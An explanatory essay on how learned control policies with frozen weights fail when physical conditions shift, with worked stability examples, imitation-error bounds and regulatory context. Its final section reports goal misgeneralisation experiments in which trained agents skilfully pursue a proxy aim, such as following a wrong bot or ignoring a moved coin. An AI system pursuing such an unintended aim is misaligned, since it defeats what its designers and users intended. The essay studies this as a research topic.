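# How control policies with frozen weights fail when physical conditions change

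## Frozen policies, the conditions they were trained for, and the argument that freezing is not enough

A control policy is a rule that turns observations of a physical system into commands for it. Engineers write the rules for household thermostats by hand, but in a growing number of robots, vehicles and industrial plants the rule is a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Makers often freeze the weights before the machine enters service. The policy then cannot retrain or rewrite itself, so the same network keeps producing commands as joints wear, loads get heavier, cameras get bumped and roads ice over. How does such a controller fail when physical conditions change, and does its inability to modify itself make it safe?

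Take a learned cruise control. Ten times a second it receives the car's speed and the speed the driver has set, and it puts out a throttle position. The network that does this is the policy. The car, with its engine, its load and the road under it, is the plant, which is the control engineer's word for whatever physical thing the commands act on (a robot arm is a plant, and so is a patient's blood sugar). More throttle makes the car go faster, the sensor measures the new speed, and the new reading goes back into the network to produce the next command. That cycle is the closed loop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write it in three lines, which amount to this:

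- next state = f(state, command, disturbance)
- measurement = h(state, sensor noise)
- command = π(measurement, target)

Here f is the physics of the plant, h is the sensor, and π is the policy, which contains the weights. Freezing the weights fixes π, but f, h and the disturbances can still change, and most failures start with those changes.

Suppose the maker trained the network on dry roads, with one to four people aboard and slopes of up to 6 per cent. The training distribution is the range of those conditions and how often each came up. If only one drive in ten thousand included a 6 per cent slope, errors on that slope had very little effect on training, even though it was within the range. A car pulling a caravan is outside the distribution.

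### Where the weights come from

There are three common ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, someone records what an expert observed and did, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the expert's. The expert may be a human driver, or a slower controller that needs too much computation to run in the car. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out commands, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour commands that scored well. Designers often vary the simulated friction and masses at random (domain randomisation) in the hope that the real car falls within the simulated range. Schoellig and colleagues caution that the resulting loss of performance is hard to characterise in advance. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a reward, but trains only on logs of past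 operation instead of trying out commands.

All three share a gap, because training improves an average over the situations in the data, and a situation that never occurs there adds nothing to the average. Many functions give the same throttle settings on slopes from 0 to 6 per cent. On a slope of 12 per cent, one of them might open the throttle fully, another might hold the setting for 6 per cent, and another might close it. All of them get the same training score, so the network's architecture and chance details of the training run determine which one it learns. Networks do often extrapolate sensibly, but the training doesn't require them to.

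Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes a worse version, in which a controller "exploits" the errors of its learned component. Far from the training data, a faulty model can make a bad action look good, and the controller picks it for that reason. Control theory offers guarantees against some of this, but they depend on added structure. Schoellig and colleagues' table comparing methods lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, consider robots that push and grasp objects, and judge it generally infeasible to cover every deployment scenario in training.

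### What counts as frozen

A policy is frozen if its weights stay the same throughout operation, so the same function always maps the history of its inputs to the next command. The difficult cases depend on that history, because it can change how the policy behaves even though the weights are fixed.

A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 is frozen, because its rule never changes. Its output at 20 degrees still depends on whether the heating is already running. Turning the dial doesn't change the rule, since the target temperature is one of its inputs.

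A cruise control with an integrator also keeps a running total of past errors. In this example, the throttle is 0.05 times the current shortfall in speed plus 0.01 times the total shortfall so far, counted once a second. On a hill, the car sits 4 km/h below its target, so the first term contributes 0.2. The second term grows by 0.04 every second while the gap persists, so after ten seconds it has added 0.4, and the car climbs. This controller is also frozen, even though it looks as though it has learned about the hill, because the constants 0.05 and 0.01 stay the same and only the stored total changes.

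A network with memory does the same on a larger scale. After training on many simulated cars, it may infer from the last few seconds of driving that the current car is heavy, and apply more force. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counts this as adaptation even though the network's parameters stay fixed. That seems right, and it means that a policy with frozen weights can still change its behaviour.

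Engineers can also add adaptive components around a frozen network. Saxena and colleagues use a frozen policy to bring the gripper to the object, then switch to a controller that tunes its commands as it runs. The system as a whole adapts, so its abilities should not be credited to the frozen policy alone.

If a developer ships new weights to a fleet of cars every month, each car is frozen between releases, but the product still changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The maker of a learned system may collect data in service, train on it and deploy an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system this way, so the assurance has to cover the learning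 process itself.

US medical regulators have taken a similar approach. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for makers who want to alter such a device after its approval. According to the Federal Register notice of an earlier version (2024), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The maker can then make those modifications without a new submission for each one.

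So a policy can be frozen in operation and still get new weights with each release. This differs from self-modification because people outside the device make the change and can test the new weights before releasing them. Monthly releases limit how long a known mismatch can last, but they don't help a car that meets an unknown one between releases. An update can also introduce faults. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists model updates and changes in operating context among the things to which AI systems may be sensitive.

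The same weights can give different commands if someone compresses them to lower numerical precision or runs them on another chip. Wibowo and colleagues call this a policy-implementation shift. Strictly, then, a frozen policy means fixed weights plus the software and hardware that run them.

### Five kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a policy operates in and its training distribution. The term covers quite different physical events, and a policy's robustness to one is poor evidence of its robustness to another.

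The simplest case is an unfamiliar state, such as when a gust flips a drone onto its back. The motors, air and sensors all behave as they did in training, but no training flight included that attitude, so the network's output there is an accidental result of fitting it to other attitudes.

Changed plant dynamics are harder to spot, because the state may look ordinary while the same command produces a different motion. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm carrying a box of cream cheese to a basket, and added a load of 35 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.6 kilograms, that did not show in the camera image. The policy planned the same motion and sent the same commands as on the original robot, and the box fell short. Across eleven hidden changes, including weak joints, delayed commands and payloads, five frozen policies succeeded in 27.8 per cent of attempts on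 average. One of the five, Cosmos Policy, succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on the unaltered robot in a separate run of the tests.

When a sensor changes, the plant still works normally but the readings are wrong. If a car's new tyres have a circumference 5 per cent larger, a cruise control that counts wheel turns will hold 105 km/h while its input reads 100. Wibowo and colleagues give an example of why watching the input may not catch such faults. A robot starts on the left side of a room 70 per cent of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. "Left" still appears in 70 per cent of the starting images, so the statistics of the images are unchanged, and the fault can be detected only once the robot moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

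In a new operating regime, the right action can change even when the physics and sensors have not, so a policy can control a vehicle well and still choose wrongly. A car behind a stationary vehicle can normally pull out and pass, but American drivers have to stop if that vehicle is a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its robotaxi software after some of its cars drove past such buses. Wibowo and colleagues would call the school bus case a change in the reward, because the same manoeuvre from the same position now deserves a different score.

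Finally, a policy can cause the shift itself, even when nothing outside the controller changes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from the fact that an imitator's actions affect what it observes next. A careful human driver never drifts onto the verge, so recordings of their driving contain no examples of getting back from it. One small steering error by the imitator leads to views that the driver never had, which makes further errors more likely, and these can compound.

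Wibowo and colleagues would not call this last case a distribution shift. They define a shift as a change in some mechanism that generates the data, and they treat the states a policy reaches through its own behaviour as effects. That is a sensible rule for diagnosis, since the verge example has no broken part to find. For safety, however, this stricter definition obscures the fact that the policy is outside its training data either way. The verge example shows that this can happen even if the world stays perfectly constant.

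Real cases combine these. Towing a caravan changes the car's dynamics, so the car slows on a hill to a speed it never had in training, and the network then sets the throttle based on an input its training data didn't cover.

### The argument

Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that alter themselves, and some engineers freeze policies out of caution. Saxena and colleagues, for instance, run only the frozen part of their trained system "to prevent policy drift". The argument that freezing is not enough to make a system safe has five premises.

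Premise 1: Freezing fixes the mapping from input history to command.

Premise 2: Training tests that mapping only on conditions like the training data.

Premise 3: Physical systems leave those conditions.

Premise 4: The policy then keeps issuing commands, some of them harmful, and need not signal that anything is wrong.

Premise 5: Where the policy has authority over the plant and there is no effective check on it, harmful commands do damage.

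Conclusion: The inability to self-modify does not suffice for safety.

The conclusion is only that freezing a policy does not guarantee its safety, so one realistic case in which all the premises hold is enough to establish it. This may even seem too easy, since nobody assumes that an object is safe just because it cannot modify itself. The more interesting questions are how often the last three premises hold at once and how bad the result can be. Answering them takes evidence, and each premise faces a serious objection.

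Freezing a policy's weights fixes its mapping from histories to commands, almost by definition. A critic can accept this and reply that it shows almost nothing about whether the policy can adapt, because a fixed mapping can itself be a procedure for adapting.

The natural response to the limits of training is to train more broadly. With enough randomised simulation, or a large enough general-purpose model, the training data may already include the conditions that matter. A maker can also test a policy beyond its training conditions, but only under conditions the maker has thought of.

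Regulators agree that physical systems leave their training conditions. The FAA expects developers to consider the whole range of conditions over a product's life, and accepts that departures from that range may affect how the AI performs. Kang objects and proposes keeping the system within the states its data covers well, using an additional function that rules out any command after which the plant could no longer avoid thinly covered states.

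A frozen policy keeps issuing commands when conditions change because a network computes an output for any input of the right shape. The cruise control will return a throttle position for a reading of 900 km/h as readily as for one of 90. Whether the output does harm depends on the system being controlled. Most failures one would expect in a benchmark of household tasks are harmless, such as a box landing short of a basket or time running out, but a similar shortfall in a car's braking could cause a crash. The mismatch between training and current conditions can be detectable. Cosmos Policy also predicts the camera images that should follow its commands, and Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between predicted and actual images distinguished altered robots from unaltered ones almost perfectly for most of the changes they tried (0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), though less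 well for payloads (0.78 to 0.83). The premise that the policy "need not signal" its failure still holds, because the frozen policy does nothing with this gap unless someone builds an alarm that uses it.

A defender of frozen policies will say that competent operators don't give them unchecked authority, and that a layer outside the network should correct bad commands. This is partly right. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose leaves the policy unchanged, estimates from the robot's motion how it now responds, and rescales the commands accordingly. It raised average success under the eleven hidden changes from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent, but more than a third of the attempts still failed. Human supervision is an older check, and some designs would have little of it. The highest of EASA's levels of AI in aviation covers operations with limited or no real-time human intervention.

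The argument allows that frozen policies may often keep working when conditions change. *ForceHarness* (2026) describes frozen general-purpose models steering a robot through four tasks that depend on touch, such as judging weights and fitting a peg into a hole. The test then changed hidden quantities, such as the masses, which went from 0.15 and 0.60 kilograms to 0.30 and 0.45, and the error in the reported position of the hole, which rose from 15 to 25 millimetres. With the model GPT-6 Astra, the system succeeded in 69 episodes after the change, six fewer than before and about the same as an expert controller, which succeeded in 68. A conventional policy with force sensing dropped from 151 successes in 200 to 117. Much of the difference arose because the general models' written instructions included the new ranges, which only those models could read. Such instructions help only when somebody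 knows what has changed, so they would not cover a joint that has worn without anyone noticing.

The argument that freezing is not enough does not imply that a policy that keeps learning would be safer. The FAA warns that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance and weaken their original safety profile. In trials by Zhang and colleagues, one method that kept updating its model of the robot during operation cut the success rate on a healthy robot from 95 per cent to 47.5 per cent.

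## How feedback turns a mismatch into a physical failure

With a simple enough plant and policy, one can calculate exactly which changes a frozen controller survives. Take a self-balancing scooter, and let x be its tilt in degrees. The controller runs ten times a second, and from one step to the next the tilt follows

- x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t)

Here u is the motor command and b is the effect of one unit of command on the tilt. If the motor does nothing, the tilt grows by 10 per cent a step, because a leaning scooter falls further. The example leaves out a real scooter's speed and rate of tilt. The policy is u = −0.9x. The designer chose its only weight, 0.9, for b = 1 and then froze it.

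Putting the policy into the plant equation gives the closed loop:

- x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.9b)·x(t)

With b = 1, each step multiplies the tilt by 0.2, so 5 degrees becomes 1 degree, then 0.2, then 0.04.

A flat battery lowers b, and a lighter rider might raise it. The tilt still dies away as long as the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means that 0.9b has to lie between 0.1 and 2.1, and b between about 0.11 and 2.33. The motor could lose most of its effect, or double it, and the scooter would stay up. Feedback makes this possible because if a command does too little, the next reading is still too high, and the next command makes up some of the difference. This is also why frozen policies often keep working on plants that differ from the ones in training.

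Outside the range, feedback makes the tilt grow. At b = 2.5 the multiplier is −1.15, so a tilt of 1 degree becomes −1.15 degrees, then 1.32, then −1.52. After 20 steps, or two seconds, it is about 16 degrees. Each command pushes in the right direction but is sized for b = 1, so it overshoots and leaves a larger tilt, which produces a larger command.

A small increase in b is enough to make the scooter fall. At b = 2.3 the multiplier is −0.97 and the scooter slowly settles, but at b = 2.4 the multiplier is −1.06 and it falls. A maker who tested at b = 2 would have seen the tilt shrink by 30 per cent a step and might reasonably have thought the scooter would stay upright.

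### Wrong readings and late readings

The control loop can fail even when the plant remains exactly as designed, because the policy acts on the measured tilt, which can differ from the actual tilt.

If the tilt sensor sticks at zero, the command is also zero, and the tilt grows by a factor of 1.1 a step, or nearly sevenfold in 20 steps. A different function of the same reading wouldn't help, because an upright scooter also gives a reading of zero. How much this fault matters depends on the machine being controlled. In a machine that settles by itself, with a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.1, the error would shrink by 10 per cent a step even with the sensor stuck.

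If the sensor is mirrored, so that it shows −x, the command has the wrong sign. The multiplier becomes 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, so the tilt doubles every tenth of a second.

A constant sensor bias is harder to notice. If the sensor shows x + d, where d is the bias, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) − 0.9d, which settles at x = −1.125d. With a bias of 4 degrees, the scooter ends up leaning 4.5 degrees the other way, but the sensor shows −4.5 + 4 = −0.5 degrees, so anyone watching the readings would think the controller was working. Adding an integrator, as in the cruise control described earlier, would bring the reading to exactly zero and leave the scooter leaning by 4 degrees, which would make the fault even harder to spot.

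Delay is the remaining case. If each reading arrives one step late, the loop becomes

- x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.9x(t−1)

The tilt x can be multiplied by the same number z at each step only if z² = 1.1z − 0.9, and it grows if a solution for z has size greater than 1. Both solutions are complex numbers of size √0.9, about 0.95, so the tilt swings back and forth and the swings shrink by about 5 per cent a step. This is much slower than the original 80 per cent, but the scooter stays up. With readings two steps late, the condition is z³ = 1.1z² − 0.9, whose largest solutions have size 1.13, so the swings grow roughly elevenfold in 20 steps.

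Changes that are harmless one at a time can also cause failure together. Raising b from 1 to 1.2 improves the original loop, because the multiplier falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The loop also stays stable if the only change is a delay of one step. With both changes, the size of z is √(0.9 × 1.2), or about 1.04, and the swings grow, because the delay lowers the upper limit on b from 2.33 to 1.11. A maker who tested the stronger motor and the slower sensor separately would have passed both.

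### Margins and the region of attraction

A stability margin is how much a loop can change in one particular way before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is how much the strength of the response can change. In the scooter, the response can grow by a factor of 2.33, but only by a factor of 1.11 with one step of delay. The phase margin is how much later the response can come, which engineers measure as an angle of the oscillation. In the scooter it is about 59 degrees, and one step of delay uses up about 50 of them.

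For any policy u = −kx, the safe values of b run from 0.1/k to 2.1/k. Changing the weight k moves this range up or down, but the top is always 21 times the bottom. If b might vary by more than a factor of 21, no fixed k is safe for all its possible values. For a plant that multiplies its error by 1.5 a step instead of 1.1, the ratio is only 5. So the faster a machine falls over without control, the less variation in b a fixed response of this kind can tolerate.

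Margins describe small errors. Recovery from large errors is also limited by the motor's maximum output. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. At a large positive tilt, the policy's command exceeds this limit, and the loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − b. With b = 1, the tilt shrinks only if it started below 10 degrees. The region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop brings the plant back, is therefore between −10 and 10 degrees.

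If the motor's effect is halved, small tilts still die away, with a multiplier of 0.65, but the region of attraction also halves, to 5 degrees either way. A bump that tips the scooter by 7 degrees, which it used to survive, now makes it fall. A test with gentle pushes would not have revealed this loss. At 7 degrees, full power from the weakened motor still leaves a tilt of 7.2 degrees at the next step, so the frozen weight does not cause the fall, and no policy, adaptive or otherwise, could prevent it.

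### A pendulum that balanced in simulation

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) encountered such a mismatch with a real pendulum, about 33 centimetres long and hinged to a motorised cart on a track. They trained two policies with the same small network and reinforcement learning algorithm, but in different simulators. One simulator used detailed equations for the laboratory equipment, while the other used a textbook simplification that left out the damping of the cart and hinge, ignored some rotational energy, and treated the motion as linear around the upright position.

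Both policies learned to balance the pendulum in simulation. In the laboratory, the policy from the detailed simulator kept it upright and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The other policy failed in three of five runs, even though nobody touched the pendulum. The pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds in another and almost 30 seconds in a third. In the other two, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly.

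Xu and Tran ran the weaker policy in the better simulator, a test that could be done before moving to the hardware. The pendulum balanced, and the only oddity was that the cart strayed slightly beyond its limit of 20 centimetres from the centre.

In a wider test, Xu and Tran simulated 40 seconds of control from each of 80,979 starting states. In the detailed simulator, the policy trained there succeeded from 57 per cent of them, and the policy trained in the simple simulator succeeded from 20 per cent. The policy trained in the simple simulator succeeded from 33 per cent when tested in that simulator. Xu and Tran had picked many of the starting states because they were close to earlier successes, so the percentages are useful for comparing the policies but do not measure the full region of attraction.

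Xu and Tran suspect that omitting the cart's damping caused the failures. They calculated how strongly each of twelve physical parameters affected the motion, and cart damping ranked fifth under the weaker policy and ninth under the better one. The evidence is indirect, since they did not train a third policy with only the damping restored, and a motor constant ranked even higher than damping under the weaker policy. I think the most useful detail for a designer is that the same analysis found the omitted parameters had little effect when no controller was running, so leaving them out looked reasonable.

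 With a policy in the loop, the cart's damping mattered.

### How an imitator's errors add up

An imitator's small errors can compound, as with the car that drifts onto the verge. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance. The bound grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 could mean being off the road. Suppose also that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the imitator would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average. If mistakes had no after-effects, they would add at most 0.1 to the expected total penalty.

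But a mistake can affect later steps. Until its first mistake, the imitator follows the expert's path exactly, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most the error rate on the expert's path at that step. After that mistake, the imitator may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, for a total of at most T. The error rates over all the steps add up to Tε, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

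In the example, that is an average loss of up to 10 steps instead of 0.1. The loss reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, which gives a 10 per cent chance of losing all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, the average loss is about 5 steps. In both cases, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the average loss.

This is a worst case, and in many plants errors do less damage. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. But here ε must be the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into, and recordings of the expert don't contain those.

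Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects them. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings, then runs that policy and records the situations it reaches. The expert labels each one with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled examples to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained on its recordings often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert was never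 in. DAgger fixed much of that too.

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can say what to do in situations the expert would never have got into. It also requires running half-trained policies, which is fine in a game but riskier in a car. The labels are correct only for the plant that produced them. On the scooter with b = 1, the right command for a tilt of 1 degree is −0.9. At b = 2.5, an expert who wanted the same fivefold reduction in tilt would command −0.36, and more labelling at b = 1 would not add that command to the data.

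### Why continuous actions can be worse

The T²ε bound counts any difference from the expert as a mistake. That makes sense for pressing a button, but it also makes a throttle setting of 0.301 a mistake if the expert chose 0.300. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get very close to a continuous function while almost never matching it exactly, in which case ε is effectively 1 and the bound is useless.

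An alternative is to measure how far the imitator's commands are from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even a small difference can lead to errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. In their family of problems, the plant settles without control, the expert also keeps it stable, and both behave smoothly. An algorithm can learn the expert's commands with a small error ε along the expert's path. But for any algorithm of the kind they consider, at least one problem in the family leads to an error of at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε, up to a ceiling, when the imitator controls the plant. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

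The proof uses two plants whose demonstrations look identical because they never move in the direction that would distinguish the plants. Each plant's expert would destabilise the other plant. A simpler version fits the scooter, though it starts from an unstable plant. The tilt follows x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t), with the sign unknown. The policy u = −0.9x multiplies the tilt by 0.2 at each step if the sign is plus and by −2 if it is minus. For any policy u = kx, at least one of the two multipliers has a magnitude of 1.1 or more.

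A policy with memory can avoid this failure. For example, it can command −1.1x at one step and +1.1x at the next. One of these commands cancels the tilt exactly, whichever sign is correct, so a 1-degree tilt is gone within two steps and never exceeds 2.2 degrees. A policy could also infer the sign from the plant's response to its first command. Both policies have frozen weights, and the second is a small example of in-context adaptation.

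The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the plant's dynamics and has only the demonstrations, with no trial runs and no expert to ask. It also assumes that the policy has no memory, that its output varies smoothly with the state, and that any randomness in it is the same in every state. The theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists in the family, so it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular robot.

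Changing the assumptions can make the result better or worse. If the plant may be unstable and has enough state variables, Simchowitz and colleagues find growth of 2^T for every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone, including those that produce policies with memory. But ordinary imitation avoids the exponential growth if the expert's data are well spread around the usual path.

They also simulated several methods on their difficult stable plant. As training went on, the error on held-out expert data, the usual measure of progress, fell while the error in operation rose. The plant damped out random commands, so these did better than all of the learned policies.

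Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that robot builders already use. One is action chunking, in which the policy plans several commands at once and the robot carries them out before taking another reading. If the plant settles by itself and the chunks are long enough, chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially, because the plant damps each error before the policy's response can amplify it.

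A recommended alternative for unstable plants is to add random noise to the expert's commands in part of the demonstrations and record the commands the expert intended. The data then include recoveries, and one round of collection is enough, without having to repeatedly query the expert as DAgger does. This still requires an expert who can recover from the disturbances and reasonably smooth dynamics.

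Chunking can make control worse when an unstable plant has changed. With the scooter at b = 2, the ordinary policy halves the tilt every two steps. Suppose it instead computes two commands from each reading, assuming b = 1. From a tilt of 1 degree, it computes −0.9 and then −0.18, because the first command would reduce the tilt to 0.2 if b were 1. The first command actually takes the tilt to −0.7, and the second pushes it further in the same direction, to −1.13. The tilt keeps growing with each pair of commands until the scooter falls, whereas a reading at every step would have kept it upright.

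### What a fixed controller can provably survive

Robust control is a good solution to much of this problem, and it keeps the weights frozen. Engineers specify a set of plants, rather than a single one, and prove that one controller works for all of them.

For the scooter, if b is anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the multiplier lies between 0.65 and −0.7. Every step therefore reduces the size of the tilt by at least 30 per cent, even if b keeps changing within that range. If gusts add up to 0.3 degrees a step, the tilt still ends up within about 1 degree, because at 1 degree each step removes at least as much tilt as a gust can add. This proves that changes in the plant within that range will not make the frozen policy go on to issue harmful commands.

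The proof requires an equation for the plant, limits on b that contain the true value, a working sensor, and a motor strong enough for the tilts that will occur. When engineers estimate the plant from data, they must also bound the error of the estimate. Schoellig and colleagues list methods that use such bounds to guarantee stability, but note that one common statistical method gives bounds that are too narrow if the assumed form of the model is wrong. Some faults can't be included in the set. For example, no controller that relies only on the tilt sensor can balance this scooter once the sensor has stuck at zero.

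Optimising a controller makes it robust in some designs but not in others. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. If sensors measure the plant's whole state, the regulator stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any number above one half. Usually they measure only part of the state, so engineers add a filter that estimates the rest from noisy readings. The combination, known as LQG, is still optimal for its model, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

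Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables and two adjustable settings, one for how heavily the design penalises errors and one for how much noise it assumes. When both are set to 1, a motor about 6 per cent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. When both are set to 60, 1 per cent is enough, and higher settings can make this margin arbitrarily small. A policy trained to maximise reward in a single simulator similarly has no guaranteed margin, because its objective doesn't require one.

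Neural policies are harder to certify because a proof has to cover what the network does at every state in the region. Suppose an engineer replaces u = −0.9x with a network and can show only that its response is always between −0.6x and −1.2x. The range of b that the engineer can certify shrinks from 0.11–2.33 to about 0.17–1.75. The network may well be safe over a wider range, but these bounds are not enough to prove it.

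There has been progress on this. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks that imitate a slower controller whose design includes enough margin to absorb the network's errors. Xu and Tran mention two other certificates with narrower conditions. One is for neural controllers and requires a linear plant, and the other covers disturbed inputs but not a mismatch between the model and the machine. All of these start from a mathematical description of the plant and its sensors. For a policy that steers by camera, that description would have to include how the road can look in any weather and light, which is much harder to write down than a range of values for b.

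## Losing skill and keeping skill while pursuing the wrong aim

The scooter fell because its commands were no longer the right size. A policy can also control a changed plant well but steer it toward the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in the same trained agent, which moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a scripted bot often visited the spheres in that order, so the agent earned reward by following it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past obstacles to follow it, incurred repeated penalties and did far worse than random movement. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had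 the information it needed to stop following the bot.

The upside-down agent lost its skill, a failure researchers call capability misgeneralisation. Following the wrong bot is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. "Aim" describes behaviour here. Shah and colleagues require only that the network's behaviour amounts to doing some task well, not that the network contains a goal or wants anything.

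They argue that keeping skill while pursuing the wrong aim can do more harm than losing skill, because incoherent behaviour in their game usually scores around zero. But a scooter or a moving car needs constant correction, so losing the skill to control one may be just as harmful.

### Two aims that fit the same data

Take a boiler that heats water in a sealed loop and should keep it at 60 degrees. Water expands as it warms, so the pressure rises with the temperature. In this example it is 1.4 bar at 60 degrees and changes by 0.01 bar per degree. Every minute the policy reads both gauges and changes the burner's power by some number of percentage points. Two rules it might learn are

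- change = 0.1 × (60 − temperature)
- change = 10 × (1.4 − pressure)

At 50 degrees the pressure is 1.3 bar, and both rules add 1 point. As long as the loop stays sealed, the two rules and any blend of them give the same output at every other temperature too. If w is the pressure rule's share of the blend, the training score doesn't depend on w, so training leaves w at its initial value, however much data from sealed loops is added.

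A leak then lowers the pressure by 0.3 bar at every temperature. The temperature rule still holds the water at 60 degrees. The pressure rule still holds 1.4 bar, which now requires water at 90 degrees, and a blend that gives the pressure rule weight w settles at 60 + 30w degrees. All three still control the water skilfully. If the weather turns cold, for example, the pressure rule adds power and brings the water back to 90 degrees.

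Sensor noise can make training prefer the wrong rule. Suppose the policy imitates an expert who knows the exact temperature, while its own thermometer is typically off by 1 degree and its pressure gauge is perfect. Suppose also that a share α of the training minutes come from a loop with the 0.3 bar leak. The average squared error in the command is then

- 0.01(1 − w)² + 9αw²

The first term comes from the noisy thermometer and the second from the leak. The sum is smallest at w = 0.01/(0.01 + 9α). With no leaks in the data, w is 1, and a leak in operation takes the water to 90 degrees. If 0.1 per cent of the minutes include a leak, w is about 0.53 and the water settles near 76 degrees. At 1 per cent, it settles at 63 degrees. The value of w depends on α, the share of minutes that separate the two aims, but not on the total amount of data.

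*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous kind of shift as one in which situations where the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior are rare in training but common in operation.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. Training on varied levels had made its running and jumping robust, but because the coin was always in the same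 place, the agent had not learned to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Controllers could plausibly learn similar aims, since plants have many quantities that matter only as a means to something else.

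Shah and colleagues add a case in which the policy's own success causes the shift. Their agent collects apples and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then ran it for 200 steps. In the longer runs, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. A developer who tests a controller only in short runs could miss a similar failure.

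These are games, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The examples show that the failure can happen, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Imitation learning has a version of this problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which reverses cause and effect.

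The illustration is not an experiment, but a rule of braking only when the light is on would score well. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and in ten minutes of driving the human brakes ten times for three seconds each. The rule is wrong for the first picture after braking starts, when the light is still off, and for the first picture after braking ends, when the light is still on. That is 20 errors in 6,000 pictures, so the rule is right 99.7 per cent of the time. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

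Unlike the sealed boiler, these recordings contain evidence against the rule, but only in 20 pictures. I would also class the result as lost skill, because the car isn't pursuing another aim well. The same ambiguity in training data can lead to either failure.

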